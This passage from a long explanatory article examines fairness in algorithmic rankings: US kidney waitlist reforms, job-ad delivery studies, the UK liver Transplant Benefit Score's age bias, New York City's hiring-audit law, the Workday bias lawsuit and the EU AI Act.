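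OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee overruled several committees of transplant professionals that objected to the work of notifying past candidates. But it decided against a standard list of sources because hospitals differ in size and computer systems, so a hospital can comply with a short list of its own. The notices may help more than the paperwork, since a patient who learns that the hospital found nothing can ask an old clinic for the missing test. Obayemi and colleagues also suggest that hospitals employ navigators to help patients do this.

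### What the 2014 reform could and couldn't reach

OPTN had given back waiting time once before, for a different reason. Until December 2014, a patient on dialysis normally started earning waiting time only when a hospital registered him. If he had spent three years on dialysis before anyone referred him, he joined the list with no more waiting time than someone who had started dialysis that week. A reform then counted his time from the start of dialysis, so he would join with three years' credit. This favoured Black patients, who tended to spend longer on dialysis before they reached the list. The reform also let candidates with blood type B, which is more common among Black candidates, receive some kidneys from donors with type A or AB.

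Among people on the list, the gap closed quickly. Medical Xpress (2017) reports a study that used 179,071 waiting-list records from June 2013 to September 2016 to calculate the share of candidates who received a kidney each month.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates | 1.07% | 0.95% |
| Black candidates | 0.80% | 0.96% |
| Hispanic candidates | 0.79% | 0.91% |

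Longer follow-up is less encouraging. Madhusoodanan, Schladt and colleagues (2025), in *Access to Transplant for African American and Latino Patients*, followed 290,763 candidates from 2015 to mid-2023. Black candidates received kidneys from deceased donors at a 7% lower rate than White candidates. Part of the early improvement may have come from people with many years of dialysis all moving up at once when the reform began.

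The gap grew to 22% after the researchers adjusted for medical and social differences. One likely reason is that the adjustment compares people with equal time on dialysis. Black candidates often join the list with more dialysis time, which gives them priority and hides part of their disadvantage in the raw figures. Some candidates spend months marked as inactive, when they can't receive offers, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only active time.

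The reform could not help people whom no hospital had registered. Clark-Cutaia and colleagues studied 637,951 adults who began dialysis after it took effect, and found the 13% gap in registration among them. Another study, *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis*, found that 20.7% of White patients and 20.5% of Black patients reached the list. But Black patients start dialysis younger, at an average age of 60 compared with 67 for White patients in Clark-Cutaia and colleagues' data, and younger patients are more likely to be suitable for a transplant. After adjusting for such differences, the second study found that Black patients were 14% less likely to be registered. Neither study covers the years before 2014, so they show that a gap remained after the reform but not whether it had shrunk.

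Among all Americans with kidney failure, 23% of Black patients and 38% of White patients are living with a transplant, according to *Inequality through the pipeline* (Plantinga, 2024).

### Where patients drop out

Much of the inequality begins years before a match run, and an eGFR formula without race can help only patients whose eGFR is measured. In the data of Clark-Cutaia and colleagues, 68% of White patients had seen a kidney specialist before their kidneys failed, compared with 60% of Black patients and 56% of Hispanic patients. Early care gives patients the chance to register before dialysis. In the study by Madhusoodanan and colleagues, 45% of White candidates had done so, compared with 24% of Black candidates.

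Lack of information about transplants seems to be a smaller obstacle. Clinics reported telling Black patients about the option slightly more often than they told White patients. But this comes from a form that the clinic fills in, and a brief mention may count even if the patient learns nothing from it.

The evidence on referral is mixed. Several studies have found that Black patients are less likely to be referred to a transplant centre and, if referred, less likely to complete its tests. DaVita (2022), a large dialysis company, announced research that found a racial gap in transplants but none in referrals. Dialysis clinics make many of the referrals, so the company has an interest in finding no gap there, but it could be right about its own patients. In that case the gap would arise later, during the months of scans, appointments and insurance checks that a transplant centre requires before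 it registers anyone.

Clark-Cutaia and colleagues also found that Black patients on the list received transplants at a 39% lower rate than comparable White patients. Asian patients were 18% more likely than White patients to be registered but then had a 44% lower transplant rate. The gap for Black patients is much wider than the one Madhusoodanan and colleagues found, probably mainly because Clark-Cutaia and colleagues included kidneys from living donors, who are usually relatives or friends. OPTN can't close the part of the gap that comes from living donation by reordering a match run, because most living donors choose who receives their kidney.

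Researchers may soon find it harder to trace these losses. The two large studies of dialysis patients used a national registry, which draws on a form that clinics complete when someone's kidneys fail. In 2025, the federal agency that runs Medicare removed the form's questions about race and ethnicity (CMS, 2025). In *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Data Collection*, three kidney organisations asked the agency to restore them. OPTN separately collects the race of people on the waiting list, so researchers could still check whether the list treats groups equally, but they could lose track of who never reaches it.

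### Jobs people never see and applications nobody ranks

Job seekers can also be left off the list. The accountant may never see the advertisement, or a filter may reject her before the software ranks anyone.

An employer that advertises online chooses a target audience, but the platform's software decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs and chose the same target audience for each. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the advertisements were 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

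Facebook could reply that people differ in their interests and qualifications. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications by comparing jobs that need similar ones but employ different proportions of men, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a more heavily male audience. LinkedIn showed no such difference, so a platform can apparently deliver job advertisements without it.

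Advertising prices can produce a similar result without any prediction about who suits a job. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were no less likely to click. Advertisers pay more to reach young women, so software that seeks the cheapest views shows the advertisement to more men. None of these studies tracked who applied or got a job, so they measure lost opportunities to apply rather than lost jobs.

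Filters remove people who do apply. In *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 Harvard Business School survey, 88% of employers said their hiring process rejected qualified, highly skilled candidates because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. One common filter rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than six months. The 88% is a share of employers, so it doesn't show how many qualified applicants they reject.

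LinkedIn's method would miss such a loss, because it takes its targets from the people who remain. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, all equally qualified, and a filter for employment gaps removes 30 of the women and 10 of the men. Women are now 70 of the 160 candidates, so their target falls from 50% to 44%, or from 25 women to 22 on a shortlist of 50. The 30 women whom the filter removed have no chance of being shortlisted.

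If an employer discovers a bad filter and has kept the applications, it can run them again without the filter and identify everyone it wrongly rejected, whereas a transplant hospital may have to search another clinic's files. But the employer can do less for the people it finds. The kidney patient is still waiting when his time is restored, while the accountant's vacancy is gone, and the most the employer can offer her is an early look at the next one. It can't offer even that to people who never saw the advertisement, because it doesn't know who they are.

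## Who decides what a ranking of patients is for?

American hospitals could restore lost waiting time to kidney patients because it counts towards their place in the ranking for a transplant. Most British adults who need a new liver get no credit for waiting. Since March 2018, software has ranked them by how much longer each would probably live with a particular liver than without it.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body with statutory responsibility for allocating organs in the UK, ranks patients for donated livers. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* is meant to increase the years of life gained from these livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Few people would object to either aim, but people disagree about how to count the years, what else should matter and who should choose.

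### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The scheme's Transplant Benefit Score applies to most adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and only to livers from donors whom doctors have declared brain-dead. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes what happens when an adult donor's liver of this kind becomes available:

1. Staff offer it first to priority groups, such as the most urgent patients and people who need another organ as well. If surgeons can split the liver, children and small adults have an early claim to part of it.
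2. Software then picks one of two lists at random. One time in ten, it picks the list for "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which can ruin a patient's life without bringing death close. That list runs by waiting time. Otherwise, the software picks the main list.
3. On the main list, the software leaves out anyone who weighs over 20 kg more or less than the donor, and puts preferred blood groups first.
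4. It predicts how long each remaining patient would live without a transplant.
5. It predicts how long each would live with this particular liver.
6. It subtracts the prediction without a transplant from the prediction with one, and ranks the patients by the result.

The predictions use 16 facts about the patient, including age, kidney function and blood sodium, and six about the donor. Both predictions stop at five years, or about 1,826 days:

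score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without it

Fewer liver transplants depend on the score than its prominence suggests. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a hospital, which chooses the recipient itself. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 2,389 transplants of livers offered through the main list between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding the first wave of Covid-19. Britain had about 6,600 liver transplants from deceased donors in that time.

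### What the five-year limit does

The two patients in this table are invented, and the example treats the predictions as certain.

| | Maya, 28 | Colin, 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 33 | 13 |
| Lifetime gain | 30 | 12 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 5 | 5 |
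| Five-year gain | 2 | 4 |

A transplant would add 18 more years to Maya's life than to Colin's, but the five-year score ranks Colin first. The five-year limit excludes 28 of the years she would live after a transplant and only eight of his.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the designers chose a five-year limit because they had good data for that period and not for longer ones. More data alone might not help Maya much. With a ten-year limit, she would score 7 and Colin 9, and she would overtake him only if the limit were more than 15 years. Real predictions allow for the chance of an earlier death, so she could overtake him at a shorter limit, but a modest extension may still leave many younger patients ranked behind older ones.

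Scores modelled for patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit show the same pattern. The table gives median predictions, in days.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease. Their predicted survival with a transplant was also nearly equal, because the limit hides most of the difference between younger and older recipients. Almost all of the gap in scores therefore comes from the prediction that older patients would die much sooner without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although it was meant to measure benefit.

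On the British scale of severity, a patient normally needs at least 49 points to join the waiting list. Some older patients with fewer than 49 points could reach a score likely to bring an offer, while many younger patients needed more than 60 to do so.

### Fewer deaths, older recipients

The best evidence for the scheme concerns deaths. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, some of whom developed the scheme, compared national records from before and after the change. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Death rates also evened out across age groups. A defender can therefore argue that moving livers towards older patients corrected an earlier disadvantage.

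The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic and the supply of donors also affect these numbers, so the weaker years don't prove that the score stopped working. The good early years may not be due to the score either, because the scheme also replaced regional sharing with national sharing. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this helped urgent patients in regions that had been short of livers.

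The evidence against the scheme is that livers moved from younger to older patients. The ages of people joining the list have barely changed, with a median between 54 and 56, but the ages of those receiving livers from brain-dead donors have changed by more than chance would explain.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. Those figures refute his claim, but judging whether young adults received a fair share would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

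The other routes to a transplant also have drawbacks. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. Its *NLOS* describes the livers that hospitals allocate themselves as a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. But these livers come from donors whose hearts had stopped, which roughly doubles the risk that the transplanted organ will fail.

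### When cancer seemed to lengthen life

A second problem was a plain fault in the model. In a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out predictions that made little medical sense. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, the model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Patients with cancer therefore seemed to need a transplant less, and they rarely received a liver through the score for most of the first three years.

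This probably happened because the designers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. The cancer patients in those data may have been healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both. A pneumonia model once had a similar flaw and rated asthma patients as low-risk. Those patients had done well because doctors sent them straight to intensive care.

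The scheme's defenders replied that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that an early transplant can go badly if the cancer returns. These reasons could justify ranking some cancer patients lower, but not predicting that cancer protects them. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates in October 2022. In April 2025, patient groups were still asking whether the update had worked.

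A smaller revision in May 2023 shows how much discretion people have over such a model. Being in hospital was a statistically significant predictor for patients without cancer, but NHS Blood and Transplant set its weight to zero after discussion in two committees. The same bodies could also change how the model uses age.

### Who should get the first liver?

People who accept every number in Maya and Colin's table can still disagree about which of them should get the first liver.

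If urgency matters most, Colin should get the liver, because he has one year to live and Maya has three. Maya may lose little by waiting. If another suitable liver arrives within three years, both survive, whereas if she takes the first one, he may die before the next. But people like Colin keep joining the list. If one of them is always ahead of her, Maya gets a liver only when she is as close to death as they are. By then she may have lost her job and several years of ordinary life, or become too ill for surgery. "I wasn't living; I was existing," recalled one patient who had a transplant at 39 after waiting over three years.

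If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, Maya should get the liver. A health system that followed this aim strictly would put nearly every 28-year-old ahead of nearly every 63-year-old, and more older patients would die waiting.

Maya also has the stronger claim if everyone deserves a fair span of life, because Colin has already lived 35 years longer. This argument would favour her even if a transplant gave them the same number of extra years. British policy applies something like this argument to children. If surgeons can split a liver and a suitable child needs part of it, they must do so even when an adult needs the whole organ. But the policy treats anyone who registers at 17 as an adult, so a 17-year-old usually competes with people of Colin's age.

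Someone who thinks Maya and Colin deserve equal chances might hold a lottery or rank patients by waiting time. The scheme does a little of both for patients with variant syndromes, whom a score based on survival would seldom choose. The odds in the random draw reflect these patients' share of registrations.

Some people would also consider why a patient is ill. Trivedi said patients found the age effect especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it as children, while older people more often become ill through drinking or other habits. But a committee would have to decide how many days to subtract for drinking, and any answer would provoke fierce objections. Narayanan and colleagues think this is one reason institutions drift towards maximising survival, which is easier to calculate and looks more neutral than it is.

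Some health systems multiply each year of life by a rating of its quality, which can put disabled people at a disadvantage. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations instead ask the National Liver Offering Scheme to count how badly patients suffer while they wait for a transplant. A patient with constant itching or repeated infections would then move up the list. The organisations concede that suffering is hard to compare across diseases, and doctors would need a measure that patients and hospitals couldn't easily inflate.

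### Would a simpler rule avoid the problem?

A reader who replied to Narayanan and colleagues objected that the old system also used a statistical rule. Hospitals estimated need with a formula based on a few blood tests, and some critics of the new score want to replace it with another formula. The reader argued that scarcity makes some rule for prioritizing patients unavoidable, and that using more variables doesn't make a rule unjust.

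This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish scores. Narayanan and colleagues don't go that far, and they accept that doctors can't compare everyone on a national list each time a liver arrives. But the two systems differ in how much discretion doctors have, as well as in their number of variables. Under the old system, regions shared out the livers and each hospital assessed its own patients, so doctors could take some account of a young patient's circumstances. The new system sends most livers from brain-dead adult donors to a patient selected by software, and doctors can't overrule the score to move someone up.

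Scarcity also depends partly on how the health system uses the livers it has. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, reports in *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* that 584 adults were on the active waiting list at the end of March 2025. In the year before, surgeons transplanted only 309 of the 727 livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, largely because they feared that the organs were damaged. A technique that restores blood flow to the organs could allow about 150 more liver transplants a year, roughly 17% more than the recent average of about 880. More than 1,100 people join the list each year. More patients like Maya and Colin would both get a liver, but one would still have to be treated before the other.

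Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the age bias:

- The designers could collect better data on long-term survival.
- They could add a fairness constraint that keeps the ages of recipients close to an agreed pattern.
- They could stop using age in the predictions.

The constraint would work much like the ones that LinkedIn and others use to control the shares of men and women in a ranking. Engineers could enforce a 25% share for patients under 45, for example, but couldn't calculate whether 25% was right. Setting the target at their share of the list would favour equal chances, and setting it higher would favour a fair span of life.

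Dropping age would help the younger patients in the Edinburgh data, who were as ill as the older ones by other measures. Narayanan and colleagues dislike this remedy because removing a sensitive variable often doesn't remove the bias, though they think the public would find it easier to accept. If older patients do die sooner at the same level of illness, dropping age could also lead to more deaths on the waiting list.

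### Who set the aim, and who objected

The main choice, which outcomes the ranking should improve, came before the mathematics. In November 2013, a working unit began comparing ways of offering livers to adults. Its task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. A year later, the unit recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit.

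Allen and colleagues describe how the designers tested this idea by simulating rankings by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. They compared the rankings on deaths and years of life, and ranking by the difference did best. Neither criterion measured how each ranking would divide livers between age groups. A system could therefore do best while moving livers from young adults to older ones, even if nobody had decided that it should.

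The Liver Advisory Group, which advises on the rules, consisted mainly of clinicians. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gave one vote to each transplant centre and one to a representative for children. Young adults had no representative of their own. The group discussed the principles behind its policies with patient organisations at annual meetings, but those organisations had no vote.

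In 2015, a patient group warned through official channels that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients gain. It noted that children had their own priority while young adults would have to compete with everyone else, and wrote that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". The scheme started in 2018 with the limit in place, and the 2022 revision kept it. Narayanan and colleagues don't know why the warning had so little effect. They suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the age bias was, and note that a 2024 paper by the developers mentions the limit but not its effect on younger patients.

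Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned of the score by accident, according to the Financial Times. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, she was told more than once that she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the Lancet letter, and his team. Using it, she could see how strongly the score favoured older patients. Patients can do this without following the statistics, but only if they have access to a working copy of the score.

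### Appeals to join the list

Britain already has an appeals body for liver patients, but it decides who may join the list, not how the score ranks them. The National Appeals Panel began in January 2011 and considers patients who don't meet the normal criteria. A patient's doctors submit the case. The other transplant centres each have one vote, and four votes are enough to approve it.

The panel generally looks for a better than even chance of surviving five years after the transplant with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year or a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. Poor quality of life can therefore get a patient onto the list, but it does not raise their Transplant Benefit Score afterwards.

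Between 2011 and 2020, the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128 of them, or 86%. Most of the 19 it rejected involved cancer. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later. These results suggest that the panel can recognise good candidates whom the standard criteria miss. Doctors probably submit only their strongest cases, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that the panel is lenient.

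Approval did not guarantee a liver. Ten of the approved adults became too ill for a transplant while they waited, and two died. Patients the panel approves are ranked under the ordinary rules, except those it accepts as super-urgent, who go to the front.

A panel that heard appeals about priority would have a harder job than the existing panel, which handles about 15 cases a year. More than 900 adults join the non-urgent list each year, and almost all of them would like to be higher on it. Each successful appeal would also move down someone else, who would not be there to object. Fixed rules that gave extra points for certain diagnoses would be easier to apply consistently, but they would miss the unusual patients for whom appeals are most useful.

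### The 2025 review

After patients and health workers raised concerns, NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, said the recommendations would go to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers. Patients and the public could comment on a draft at online meetings in September 2025. This gave them more say than in 2015, but the final decision stayed with the same institution.

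PSC Support's response to the draft describes several proposed changes:

- a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and more clinical factors
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- extra points for some diagnoses, within a single system
- a way to appeal against a patient's priority
- a calculator with which people could work out a score

A score based on need would formally change the purpose of the ranking, but the practical change might be smaller because the present score already measures mostly need. The treatment of age could matter more. If Maya and Colin are equally ill and the new score ignores age, they would score about the same, and the extra points or the measure of suffering might decide who ranks higher.

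The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe had co-written the Lancet letter about implausible results. The bulletin also reported that every solid-organ advisory group now had patient partners, and that they had to be present for a meeting to make valid decisions. Requiring their presence does not necessarily give them a vote.

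Progress on the new ranking rules has been slower. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026), in force from 17 March 2026, still places patients in the old tiers. Some adults with sudden, severe liver failure go into a tier named after a childhood cancer, and staff add points to get them into the agreed order. It is unclear whether any of the proposed changes to the score had taken effect by late 2026. PSC Support had already complained that earlier changes agreed by the responsible groups went unimplemented for more than five years. It asked for proper resources and better computer systems, and did not blame the doctors or the mathematics.

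Wider participation takes time. Narayanan and colleagues want a democratic debate about the ethics behind rankings of patients, but they also cite the development of the American algorithm for allocating donor kidneys. The public found faults that the designers had missed, but the process took a decade, during which a far worse system remained in use.

### Two faster corrections

Institutions can sometimes change a ranking quickly. In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals used a points formula to allocate their first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine among staff. Only seven of more than 1,300 trainee doctors made the list, although many of them treated Covid patients in person. The formula gave weight to age and to the risk in a person's usual workplace, but the trainees were mostly young and moved between departments. After they protested, hospital leaders apologised and promised to revise the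 plan.

The trainees had advantages that liver patients lack. They worked in the same place, could see who was getting the vaccine and knew which managers to confront. More doses were on the way, so moving trainees up the list only delayed other people's protection. With livers, if Maya moves up the list, Colin may never get another offer.

Even the rules for allocating scarce organs can change under enough pressure. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHS Blood and Transplant used to place children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older. Children were waiting five times as long as adults. After pressure from doctors and families, the organisation announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for these hearts from the following week.

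## What do laws, audits and lawsuits add?

The doctors and families who objected to the rules for children's hearts knew who was waiting and for how long. A job applicant usually learns only that she didn't get the job. She can't see the ranking, so she can't tell whether it was fair. Legislators have tried to help by requiring employers to test their software and publish the results. Some applicants have gone to court instead.

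### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may screen people with an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that the employer doesn't have to offer one.

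The auditor works out what share of each group the software selects, then divides that share by the share for the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. Part of an example from the city's rules appears here.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
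| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Black applicants' ratio is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84, just above the four-fifths threshold. Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of race and sex. The software in the city's example selects 7 of 17 Native American women. Their ratio against White men is 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90, so a ratio based on so few people means little. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do.

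The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under other laws. The audit also does not cover age or disability.

For software that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure works poorly for rankings. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but the top 20 could all be men, and a recruiter may look only at those 20.

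### Who decides whether the law applies?

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output as the sole factor, as the factor with the most weight, or to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. So if two employers use the same software, one may need an audit while the other does not. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

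That test doesn't account for position bias. A recruiter may make every decision herself but read only the first 20 of 211 applications, so the ranking alone rules out the other 191. A regulator could argue that the employer relied solely on the software for those 191 people, but would have to investigate first.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of these employers had vacancies in the city at the time, and the students found 14 audits and 12 notices among them. By either count, about one employer in twenty had published an audit.

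The other nineteen may not have broken the law. Some don't use such software, and others have decided that theirs doesn't count. An employer could also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart, which the researchers call "null compliance". They note that employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The largest possible fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

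Enforcement has been weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department waits for complaints, but applicants seldom know what software an employer uses. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

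The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. The law may therefore have more effect than it had in its first two years.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools changed some employers' behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish selection rates for human recruiters.

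### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. In an earlier count of 13 reports, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a report typically contains dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to place it in the 53%. With that many comparisons, some low ratios will also occur by chance, especially in small groups.

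Missing data are a bigger problem. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much that could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further people gave no information, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

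The city's illustration has 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 27% if the software rejected them all and 66% if it selected them all. The reported ratio is 0.84, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

Those are extreme assumptions. If Black people instead made up the same share of the unknown group as of the known group, about 38 of the 250 would be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.77 and 0.94. That range still crosses the four-fifths line of 0.8. Across the real audits, 70% of ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumptions and 28% under the milder one.

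Some audits hardly tested the software. Employers with too little data of their own can use test data instead, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group, even if the real software is biased.

Employers may also rely on an audit that pools many companies' data, which is risky. In the pymetrics records, combining all the jobs hid the gaps in some of them.

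### Suing the company that makes the software

New York's law puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their software from a vendor. A lawsuit in California is testing whether the vendor can be liable too.

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He had applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

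American employment law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let a revised one go ahead that July. She rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants, which a human recruiter would otherwise do. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim proceed. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification.

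In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she refused to throw out claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The plaintiffs then sought permission to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, September 2026).

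Workday opposed them on 10 November 2026 and also asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it "made none of the decisions" at issue, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

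Workday says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak support for Workday, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

The stronger argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over contain no ages. Employers often avoid asking for an applicant's age so that nobody can accuse them of using it. Missing data therefore help a defendant, just as they weaken New York's audits, and plaintiffs may have to estimate ages from details such as graduation dates.

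In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled a claim by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) for $365,000. The company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant exposed the rule by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Few applicants could expose age bias in a statistical ranking this way, because a different date of birth may change the score slightly without changing the outcome.

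### A federal retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley's theory of vendor liability in a 2024 brief. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

The order did not change the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and applicants can still sue. But they must now find their own lawyers and experts, which makes cases like Mobley's more important and leaves people with small individual losses worse off. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by New York City's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, describes states and cities as working out their own approaches without broad national legislation.

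Colorado went furthest, but it replaced its law before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required employers and vendors to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out regular impact assessments. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law, due to apply from January 2027, that relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. Those rights could help an individual who spots a mistake in her record, but they are less likely to reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants, which only someone with all the data can see.

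### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that ranks or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Vendors must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system and assign competent staff to oversee it. Applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

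The Act avoids two weaknesses of the New York law. It puts duties on vendors as well as employers, and an employer can't avoid its rules by giving the score a little less weight. The Act exempts some software that does only minor preparatory work, but never software that profiles people, as software that ranks applicants normally does. However, vendors of hiring software mostly assess their own compliance, and the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a vendor could meet every requirement on paper with a system that shortlists few women.

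The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. There is no record yet of enforcement against hiring systems, so it is too early to judge whether the approach works.

### Clinical tools that use race

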